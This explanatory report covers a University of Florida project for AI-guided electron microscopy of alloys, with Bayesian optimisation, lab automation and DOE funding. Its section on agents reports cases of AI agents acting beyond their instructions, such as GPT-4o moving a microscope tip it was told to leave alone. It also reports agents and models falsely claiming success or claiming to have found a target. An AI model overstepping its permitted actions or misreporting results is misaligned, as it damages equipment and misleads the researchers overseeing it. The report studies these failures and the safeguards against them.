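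The estimates were plausible and broadly consistent with those from an established method. The surrogate also gave values for the two least deformed samples, which the established method couldn't analyze. But the two versions of the diffraction calculation led to densities that differed by a factor of roughly two to six.

The real peaks also differed from the simulated ones. The surrogate first summarises the shape of the peaks in a short list of numbers. The error in that summary was about 260 to 375 times larger for the real samples than for simulated ones held back from training, probably partly because the simulations contained single crystals, while the samples contained many grains with different amounts of dislocation. Tallman and colleagues weren't certain that the mismatch affected the density estimates.

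Udofia and colleagues attempted the harder task of predicting where the dislocations are. They simulated 10,000 states of a small aluminium crystal under compression, calculated an X-ray pattern for each and trained a network to match patterns with structures. Training on about 500 well-chosen examples brought the network close to its best performance, which suggests that a team might not need a large library of simulations.

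The predictions captured the main features of the dislocation structures, but all the tests used simulated patterns of the same kind as the training data. The crystal also kept its fcc structure and shrank by only about 1%. A metastable alloy that transformed into martensite would be far outside those conditions, so a surrogate for UF's project would need training simulations that include the transformation.

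## How the closed loop chooses the next step, and how autonomous it is

A closed loop repeatedly takes measurements, interprets them, updates the model, chooses the next step and carries it out. UF has described the measuring and interpreting, but not how the platform will choose the next step or whether a person or a program will carry it out. Other laboratories have automated both tasks, with mixed results.

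### One turn of the loop

Suppose the researchers stretch a notched sample by 2%, hold the load and scan the metal around the notch. Software sorts the diffraction patterns and finds that 30% of the area has turned into martensite. The simulation had predicted 20%, so the researchers, or a program, adjust the model until it matches the measurement. The adjusted model predicts that at 3% stretch, a plate of martensite will reach a nearby boundary between crystals. The plate could stop there or start a crack, so the best next measurement is a fine scan of that boundary at 3%. The holder stretches the sample to 3%, and the microscope moves to the boundary to begin the next cycle.

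This fast loop steers the microscope during a single test. A slow loop uses the results of whole tests to select the next alloy. Even if software selects the alloy quickly, someone still has to melt the metals together, heat-treat the casting and cut new samples, which can take days or weeks. The slow loop also needs toughness tests on larger pieces.

Making many alloys at once can save time. *Bayesian Co-Navigation of a Computational Physical Model and AFM Experiment* (2025) describes steering a physical model and a microscope together across a combinatorial library, a set of materials with systematically different compositions. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes AMASE, a system that maps which structures an alloy or compound forms under different conditions by continuously comparing theory with measurements. Both connect experiments and modelling much as Silverstein wants to, though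 neither involves pulling metal until it cracks.

### How fast the fast loop can choose

Choosing where to look next can take a fraction of a second. In *Fast closed-loop STEM navigation using vision-language models with typed decisions*, Ozawa, Takahara and colleagues (2026) had AI models search simulated microscope images of a single-layer material. After each image, the model picked one of six answers: the target was up, down, left, right, inside a central square or nowhere in view. A fixed rule turned the answer into a movement or a change of magnification. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the six answers directly instead of waiting for a written reply, so each decision took only 0.13 to 0.21 seconds.

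With this method, the four main models found a single tungsten atom in 66% to 91% of attempts. The best of them found a boundary between two crystals in only 43%, and adding noise to the images cut that to 10% or less. The lower figures are more relevant to UF, which would look for boundaries and plates more often than for single bright atoms.

Letting the best model reason in writing before it answered made the boundary search slower and worse. It falsely reported finding the boundary in 66% of attempts, compared with 2% when it answered directly. When the direct method failed, it usually ended without finding the target, which an operator would notice. Ozawa and colleagues count this as an advantage. It would matter in a materials test, where a false report could send the next measurement to the wrong place.

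Scanning and analysis would take UF much longer than choosing the next step. UF's current detector, which needs minutes for a full scan, could cover 64 by 64 points in about four seconds. At the speeds Genc and colleagues measured on a desktop computer, finding the discs in the smaller scan would take 19 to 61 seconds. A fast loop could therefore use coarse scans to find interesting places, then do fine scans only there.

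### Bayesian optimisation

The slow loop can afford few experiments, so researchers have to choose each one carefully. Many automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which starts with a statistical model fitted to the results so far. For each untested candidate, the model gives a predicted score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The uncertainty is usually larger for alloys unlike any that the team has tested. The software then calculates how much each candidate is likely to beat the best score so far, f*. This is the expected improvement:

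EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Φ(z) is the share of the curve's area to the left of z, which equals the probability that the candidate will beat f*. A candidate can have a high EI because its predicted value is good, its uncertainty is large, or both.

Suppose the best alloy so far scores 1.00. Candidate A has a predicted score of 1.05 ± 0.02, which gives z = 2.5 and an EI of about 0.050. Candidate B has a predicted score of 1.00 ± 0.20, which gives z = 0 and an EI of about 0.080. A is 99% likely to beat the best alloy, but only by about 0.05. B has an even chance of beating it, and if it does, the average gain is 0.16. The software picks B first because its EI is higher.

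The result changes what comes next. If B scores 1.10, that becomes the new f* and A's expected improvement falls almost to zero, so the team can skip A. If B scores 0.90, A is next. (This assumes that B's result doesn't change the prediction for A, which it might if the two alloys were similar.)

UF wants alloys that are both strong and tough, but a single score can hide a loss in one property behind a gain in the other. One solution is to score toughness alone and multiply each alloy's EI by the probability that it meets a minimum strength. If that probability is 95% for A and 40% for B, the results are 0.048 and 0.032, so the loop tries A first. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) cites methods for handling unknown constraints, several goals at once and failed experiments. Failures would be common in alloy design because some castings crack before anyone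 can test them.

Expected improvement (EI) is designed to find the best alloy, but the project's official title describes its goal as alloys with predictable properties, which may call for different experiments. Candidate C, with a predicted score of 0.70 ± 0.25, has an EI of only 0.014, so the software would test it last. But the prediction for C is more uncertain than those for A and B, so testing C could improve the model the most. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a method by Chitturi and colleagues that turns a user's own target into the rule for choosing experiments. The UF team could use a similar method to choose alloys that test the model instead of alloys that might beat the best one so far.

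*Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* credits Bayesian optimisation with an eightfold increase in the growth rate of carbon nanotubes in one automated system. For alloys, *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (2025) presents AutoMAT, which combines a language model, simulations and laboratory tests. It led to a titanium alloy 8.1% less dense than the aerospace alloy Ti-185, and raised the strength from 832 to 940 MPa. A second alloy was 28.2% stronger than its starting point and stayed ductile. These results are useful, but strength and density are much easier to measure than toughness.

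### The A-Lab and its disputed compounds

The best-known slow loop is the A-Lab, which made inorganic powders. Its software planned recipes from calculations and published experiments, robots carried them out, and more software interpreted the results. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, according to Chemistry World. The paper's abstract, as reproduced on QxMD, called them "novel compounds".

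Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the quality of the analysis. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed that they examine the results more fully together. Gerbrand Ceder, a senior member of the A-Lab team, defended the experiment as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray diffraction data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

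Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, more than two years after the paper. They rechecked the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the software's training data. That leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets, or about 63%. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily to science.

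Most of the A-Lab's results held up, but the dispute shows that interpreting diffraction data is hard to automate. The UF team could have a person check some identifications before they enter the model, and record doubtful ones as inconclusive.

The controversy doesn't seem to have hurt Ceder's standing with the Department of Energy. The department's July list includes Ceder's A-WILD project at Berkeley Lab, on AI workflows for laboratory discovery.

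### What an AI agent adds

Bayesian optimisation chooses among options that people have defined. An AI agent can also decide how to do the work. It is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to software and instruments. The model picks a tool, receives the result and picks another, until it judges the task complete.

In an alloy test, an agent could run the disc-finding program, find too few discs in one area and rerun it with other settings. It could write a short script to plot the share of martensite against the load, then plan the next three scans. It could also use Bayesian optimisation as a tool.

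In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for an electron microscope at Berkeley Lab. They connected the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the microscope, its 4D-STEM camera and two databases of past experiments. When they asked for images at a series of tilts, the agent wrote a to-do list, then tilted the sample in 5-degree steps, refocusing with Bayesian optimisation and taking an image each time. The agent controlled the microscope through an interface from Thermo Fisher, which also makes UF's Themis, so an agent could probably operate UF's microscope too.

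### How agents fail, and what can be done about it

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, created AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks that agents had to complete on a real atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a fine tip. GPT-4o succeeded in 65% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 in about 33%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done better than other models in earlier tests of materials knowledge, but it made errors in about 52% of its trials, often because it gave a job to the wrong part of the system. All of these models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, though the types of error are still worth knowing about.

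The most worrying failure was acting without permission. GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 5.7% of trials. In one case the researchers told it only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip in ways that could have caused damage. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking". Their safeguard was to hide the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment, and to stop the agent from installing outside software. But they classed control of the tip as a general operation, so hiding the documentation probably wouldn't have prevented those movements.

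The limits are safer in the software between the agent and the instrument. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this software blocked every command that would change the instrument's settings unless an operator had enabled such commands. It also checked each command against a list of permitted operations. For UF, the equivalent would be a maximum load and beam dose that the agent couldn't change.

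Faulty code was the most common problem on AFMBench, occurring in 21.7% of GPT-4o's trials. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026), who work for the microscope maker ZEISS, found a similar weakness when they tested agents using newer models on X-ray microscopes. The least reliable step was finding defects in a plastic sample, for which the agent wrote new code each time. Moving the sample and calculating the magnification were more reliable because the agent used fixed, tested programs.

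Johnson and Abshire recommend turning any calculation researchers need repeatedly into a program of this kind. The UF team already has published programs for finding discs and grouping patterns, so an agent would have little reason to write its own. For tasks that do need new code, *AEcroscopyWave* (2026) describes a microscope control system that includes code validation, human planning and human oversight.

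None of these limits would help with a fault the agent can't detect. Cheng and colleagues used agents to repair the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images individual atoms with a sharp needle. After lessons from a human expert, one agent restored a damaged tip in 71 minutes without further help. Another agent, using a different language model, took 116 minutes while working with a jammed motor, which the researchers had told it about.

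When the motor first jammed, however, nobody had told the agent. It took the strange readings to mean that the tip had moved off the crystal, and ordered larger movements. Even after the operator explained the problem and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. In another test the researchers deliberately bent a tip and kept this from the agent, which wrongly reported success at first and never identified the cause. (The human expert couldn't get a good image with that tip either.)

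A sample slipping in its holder could cause a similar error in UF's loop, since software might record the slip as stretching. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving agents more diagnostic measurements and keeping a clear record of what each action did. UF could, for example, compare the holder's movement with the distance between two marks on the sample. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a human expert judged success from the raw images, not from the agent's report.

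Wall and colleagues found that, even when nothing went wrong, an agent given the same request took different sequences of actions on different attempts. This is tolerable when the goal is a sharp image, but in a mechanical test it could make two alloys impossible to compare, because holding a load for longer can change the result. Wall and colleagues suggest storing standard procedures for the agent to follow. They also designed each tool so that the agent couldn't damage the microscope by misusing it, and they still want a person involved.

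Good results on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. Johnson and Abshire ran 105 versions of their agent on 53 tests, then trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.78 for new versions of the agent on familiar tests but 0.55 for unfamiliar tests. Johnson and Abshire suggest checking agents on standard samples with known dimensions or defects. UF could start with silicon-germanium layers, whose strain the team has already measured, and then use an alloy with a well-known response to load.

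Adding more agents doesn't reliably improve results. On ten AFMBench tasks, GPT-4o had a 70% success rate when several agents divided the work, compared with 58% for a single agent. In the ZEISS tests, extra agents brought no consistent benefit and generally took more time and computing.

### How much UF might automate

Software's autonomy can range from only analysing data, to recommending the next step, to carrying it out after a person approves, to acting alone within set limits. The University of Florida calls the platform "autonomous", and the official title includes the word "agentic", but the researchers describe something closer to the analysis end of this range. Spearot calls the AI a tool for interpreting data. Gianola is concerned that scientists can't make reasoned decisions fast enough, which suggests that they will still make the decisions. UF also says that deploying the framework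 at DOE facilities would give more people access to "advanced data analysis tools".

| Decision | Automated elsewhere? | What UF has described |
|---|---|---|
| Identify structures and composition | Yes, by several published programs | AI will do this |
| Focus and move the microscope | Yes, by an agent (Wall and colleagues) | Nothing specific |
| Raise or hold the load | Not in the systems above | Nothing specific |
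| Correct the simulation | Partly; AMASE compares theory with data | "Some sort of connection" between experiments and modelling |
| Choose the next alloy | Yes, with Bayesian optimisation or AutoMAT | Design is the aim, but UF gives no method |
| Make the alloy and cut samples | For powders, by the A-Lab | Nothing |
| Set the goals and accept the findings | Mostly left to people | Nothing specific |

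The platform could therefore do its analysis autonomously while people run the experiment. The loop would still be closed, but it would include a person.

If the team does let software act, a good way to decide which actions need approval would be whether a mistake can be reversed. An agent could focus and move the microscope alone, because it can undo those steps. It could ask a researcher before raising the load, since nobody can retest a cracked sample, or before giving a delicate area another dose of electrons. Mandal and colleagues decided against human approval because waiting for people would slow an automated laboratory. That is a fair objection for a laboratory running thousands of quick measurements, but at UF approval might take a few seconds, much less time than a full scan.

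### The Berkeley Lab project

Stephanie Ribet's project at Berkeley Lab appears to include a step that UF leaves out, making new alloys. Berkeley Lab says the project will combine AI structure prediction, high-throughput synthesis (making many samples quickly) and advanced microscopy to design alloys for extreme environments. With its own supply of new alloys, the Berkeley team could run the slow loop many times.

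The Berkeley project's search also appears narrower. Its title refers to "interstitial engineering", which means adding small atoms, such as carbon or oxygen, in the gaps between the metal atoms. If the team varied only these additions and not the main metals, Bayesian optimisation would have far fewer combinations to consider. UF hasn't said which elements or heat treatments it will vary. Berkeley Lab's short description also doesn't mention loading samples under the microscope or predicting toughness, which are central to UF's plan.

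Ribet is also a co-author of *TEM Agent*, so the Berkeley project already has experience letting an agent run an electron microscope. UF's team has published more on interpreting diffraction patterns from alloys. Wall and colleagues found that sending whole images to the language model gave mixed results, so their agent received only simple numbers such as the maximum brightness. For an alloy test, an agent would need more informative measurements, such as the share of martensite or the strain beside a crack. UF's programs could help provide these.

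## The hundredfold speed target and the test for further funding

The University of Florida (UF) expects its platform to speed up data interpretation "more than 100 times". The only baseline it has given is that terabytes of data typically take weeks to analyse, and it hasn't said which steps count as interpretation.

### What the target would mean for one test

If analysing a terabyte takes two weeks, or 336 hours, a hundredfold gain would reduce that to about 3.4 hours. (All the inputs in this example are illustrative, not UF's.) A terabyte holds 29 of the 34-gigabyte scans from the earlier example, and recording all 29 takes about 2.1 hours at 1,000 patterns per second. The analysis would nearly keep pace with the microscope, but keeping up completely would require a gain of about 160-fold.

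For researchers deciding what to do next, the time per scan matters more, and it would fall from 11.6 hours to about 7 minutes. They could reasonably hold a sample under load for 7 minutes and then choose where to scan, but holding it overnight would give the metal far more time to creep.

The answer also depends on how the team counts two weeks. If the team means two 40-hour working weeks, a hundredth of that is 48 minutes, well under the recording time.

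To reach the hundredfold target, the team would probably have to remove most of the human work as well as speed up the computing. At the desktop speeds given earlier, finding the discs in 29 scans would take about 9.8 hours and template matching another 41.7. That leaves more than 280 of the 336 hours for choosing settings, checking maps, starting over and waiting. If the computing became instant and nothing else changed, the whole analysis would be only about 1.2 times faster.

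A fair test would give the same scans to the new platform and to someone skilled in the old method, then time how long each takes to produce a reliable map. Timing a single step can be misleading. The 98-fold speedup from Je and colleagues' transformer fell to about fivefold when the total included disc-finding. The new maps would also have to be at least as accurate as the old ones.

### What it would mean for designing an alloy

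Analysis is only part of the work of designing an alloy. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the part's share of the total time, s is how many times faster the part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

Suppose one design cycle takes 26 weeks, including casting the alloy, heat-treating it, cutting samples, testing them and analysing the data. If the analysis takes 3 of those weeks, p is about 0.115. Making the analysis a hundred times faster then shortens the cycle from 26 weeks to about 23, which is only 1.13 times faster. If analysis takes 80% of the time, the same gain makes the cycle 4.8 times faster.

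| Process | Analysis 10 times faster | Analysis 100 times faster | Instant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design cycle, 3 of 26 weeks spent on analysis | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Design cycle, 80% spent on analysis | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Recording and analysing one scan, as above | 9.5 | 62 | 160 |

The hundredfold target therefore matters most for the fast loop, in which researchers steer the microscope during a test. For the slow loop of making and testing new alloys, a tenfold gain would bring most of the benefit. After that, the team would save more time by casting alloys or cutting samples faster.

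Better analysis could still shorten the slow loop by reducing the number of alloys the team has to make. If the team found a good alloy after five attempts instead of ten, the work would take about half as long, even if each attempt took the same time. The promise in UF's story of "drastically reducing development timelines" depends more on choosing alloys well than on analysing data quickly.

In its call for applications, the Department of Energy (DOE) sets an even larger goal for this research area. It hopes AI can cut the time between discovering a material and selling a product from "many years to decades" to months or a few years. That would also require faster manufacturing and safety testing, which UF's story doesn't cover.

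### What Phase I has to show

The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) says that the $500,000 to $750,000 for the nine months of Phase I has to cover the whole team, including indirect costs such as buildings and administration. Split between two universities and possibly a company, the money would pay for a few researchers and some microscope time.

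Each team has to measure its AI advantage. DOE's examples include better predictions, closer links between data and experiments, faster discovery and faster experimental work, but teams may also propose their own measures. UF's speed target falls under faster experimental work, and its plan to compare microscope data with simulations falls under closer links between data and experiments.

DOE is also interested in scaling, meaning how much performance improves with more data or computing power. UF could train its software on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 patterns and plot the error for each. A steady fall in error would suggest that a larger project could do better. But the curve might flatten, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' unaltered simulations.

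The call encouraged applicants to spend about half a page on "Decision Gate Metrics", the specific measures DOE would use to judge their Phase I work, and about a page on milestones. UF's application therefore probably contains a more exact version of the hundredfold target, but neither UF nor DOE has published it.

Speed would be easier to demonstrate in Phase I than better alloy design. With a 26-week design cycle, nine months is enough for one complete cycle and half of another. The team would learn more about its software by testing it on alloys it already has. It could still test prediction on a small scale by stating how much martensite a sample would form at the next load before measuring it.

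### Which part of the call the project fits

Each Phase I application had to address one focus area. DOE's July list of selections doesn't give each project's focus area, so UF's has to be inferred from the project's description.

The best match is 12-B, Structural Materials. It calls for interpretable AI models and "agentic experimental workflows" to understand how materials behave under stress and to control their mechanical behaviour. The official title of UF's project has similar wording.

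Another possibility is 12-F, AI-Enabled Materials Discovery, Development, and Qualification. It includes high-temperature structural materials and closed-loop autonomous systems, which both resemble UF's description. But it also covers manufacturing and qualification (the testing that shows a material is fit for use), and UF doesn't mention either as part of the project.

According to the Department of Energy's *Informational Webinar* (2026), DOE was not accepting Phase II applications in 12-F during the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, and had not yet decided which areas to include in 2027. Phase I teams in 12-F still get a review, but passing it wouldn't guarantee that DOE had money for their area. It wouldn't guarantee this for 12-B teams either, since future funding depends on Congress.

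### Partners and cost sharing

For Phase I, DOE required partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories and scientific user facilities; companies; and universities or other institutions. The UF team had two universities and Thermo Fisher, so it qualified without a national laboratory.

Phase II teams must include a company and either a national laboratory or a user facility. UF didn't name a laboratory in its July announcement and doesn't appear to have added one publicly since. It may have arranged a partner privately, since teams don't have to announce partners before they apply.

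UF could fill the gap by joining another Phase I team, which DOE allows. Stephanie Ribet's project at Berkeley Lab would be a natural choice, because it could supply both a national laboratory and new alloys. UF could contribute its tests under load and its work on diffraction patterns. There is no public sign that the two teams have discussed this, and they may prefer to compete.

A company doesn't need DOE money to count as a partner, but it has to make an intellectual contribution. Lending a microscope wouldn't be enough. For example, Thermo Fisher's engineers could meet the requirement by helping to design the link between the AI and the microscope's controls.

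If a company takes DOE money for research and development, it must pay at least 20% of the cost of its own part of the project. If Thermo Fisher's part cost $100,000, for example, DOE could pay up to $80,000, and the rest would have to come from non-federal sources. Staff time and donated equipment can count towards the company's share. DOE also expects companies together to receive no more than about 20% of the money a team requests, or $150,000 of a $750,000 award.

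Universities don't have to share the cost of basic or applied research. For demonstration and commercial application, however, DOE requires every type of institution to contribute, and the team must cover at least half the total cost. If DOE counted the installation of UF's software at a user facility as either of these, the universities could have to pay much more.

### The six-month review and the December deadline

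DOE reviews each Phase I project after six months and makes a go/no-go decision. A team has to show progress towards an AI advantage by then, so UF may not need to reach its full hundredfold target before the review. A team can ask to delay the review by up to three months to finish planned work such as experiments.

A "go" makes the team eligible for Phase II, but the team still has to compete for the money. DOE expects to select only a small fraction of Phase I teams. Projects that aren't selected end after nine months.

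The deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II is 17 December 2026, before UF's review is due. Even if UF's award had started on 22 July, the day of the selection, six months would end on 22 January 2027, and a later start would delay the review. In the call, DOE treats a Phase II proposal from a Phase I leader as one part of its go/no-go decision in the 2027 fiscal year, so it seems to want the proposal in hand when it conducts the review.

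UF has little time to collect evidence, because the project will have been running for less than five months by 17 December. Teams that applied directly for Phase II in the spring had to include preliminary results showing that AI had sped up or improved their work, and DOE may well expect the same from Phase I teams. UF could use its researchers' November paper on grouping diffraction patterns, but the speeds it reports cover only computing, not the human work that probably takes up most of the weeks.

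The Department of Energy (DOE) amended the call three times in April without changing the 17 December deadline, and its entry on the federal grants website still showed that date in late August. DOE's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), a separate notice updated on 7 October, linked to the April version of the call. The deadline had therefore probably not moved by early October, although DOE could have changed it since.

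UF might still have a chance if it misses the deadline. The call allows late applications, though DOE can reject them without review. DOE also plans another competition for both phases in fiscal year 2027, with an updated list of topics.

### What Phase II pays and how DOE chooses

Phase II awards range from $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). The original call's summary described Phase II as "3 to 5 times the Phase I award", which, taken literally, would be $1.5 million to $3.75 million. DOE later added the words "per year".

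The two descriptions agree if the multiplier applies to annual spending. A Phase I award of $500,000 over nine months is about $667,000 a year. Three times that is $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. At the top of the range, $750,000 over nine months is $1 million a year, and five times that is $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years. DOE allows budgets outside this range when a project justifies them.

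The awards so far have been towards the top of the range. The 12 projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) will receive an average of about $13 million each. They cover subjects including fusion, enzyme design and microchips for extreme environments. Universities lead at least six of them, so being a university wouldn't put UF at an obvious disadvantage.

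DOE can't afford to advance every Phase I team. Giving each of the roughly 280 teams even the $6 million minimum would cost about $1.7 billion, nearly six times the $294 million DOE expected to have for the whole call.

Reviewers give the most weight to scientific and technical merit, which for basic research includes how well a project achieves AI advantage. They then consider the methods and feasibility, followed by the team and its resources. For applied technology, they also consider commercial potential. They give the budget the least weight. UF's speed figures would help show scientific and technical merit, but reviewers also consider how the results might influence the field. A tool that other laboratories could use for many alloys would have a stronger case than one tuned to a single alloy and microscope.

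DOE can consider other factors in its final choice, including a team's performance under current awards and its willingness to share results. The first factor gives UF a reason to do well in Phase I beyond passing the six-month review.

### Using the software at DOE facilities

UF says it will design the framework for later use at DOE user facilities. The DOE Office of Science runs 28 of these, including powerful X-ray sources and centres with advanced electron microscopes. Visiting researchers usually get limited time on an instrument, so faster analysis could be especially valuable there. If analysis took 3.4 hours instead of two weeks, researchers on a five-day visit could use the results to change the next day's experiment.

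The team would first need permission to use a facility. DOE asks Phase II applicants who depend on a facility to include a document from its manager confirming access. To install software that other visitors can use, the team would also need the facility's staff to connect it to their instruments and keep it working after updates.

The analysis would have to work with different equipment, which could mean marking more patterns by hand to retrain Genc and Silverstein's disc-finding network. The Molecular Foundry's camera also records 1,500 patterns per second, 50% more than UF's, so the software would need more computing power to keep up.

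Controlling the instruments would be harder than reading their data. Software written for Thermo Fisher's controls might not work on another manufacturer's microscope. The team could avoid much of this difficulty by offering only the analysis at first and leaving control of the microscope to the facility's staff.

Supporting X-ray facilities would require a larger change. The team would have to train its networks on X-ray patterns and, for some methods, add software that matches each spot to a crystal. Working with the Michigan team might be quicker, because it already has to solve this problem for its own project.

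DOE also expects teams to put their data and models on the Genesis Mission platform when practical, with descriptions that let other authorised users find and reuse them. For UF, a useful package would include the raw scans, the microscope settings, the hand-checked labels and the software versions used to produce each map. Another laboratory could then run the same analysis and check its speed and results.
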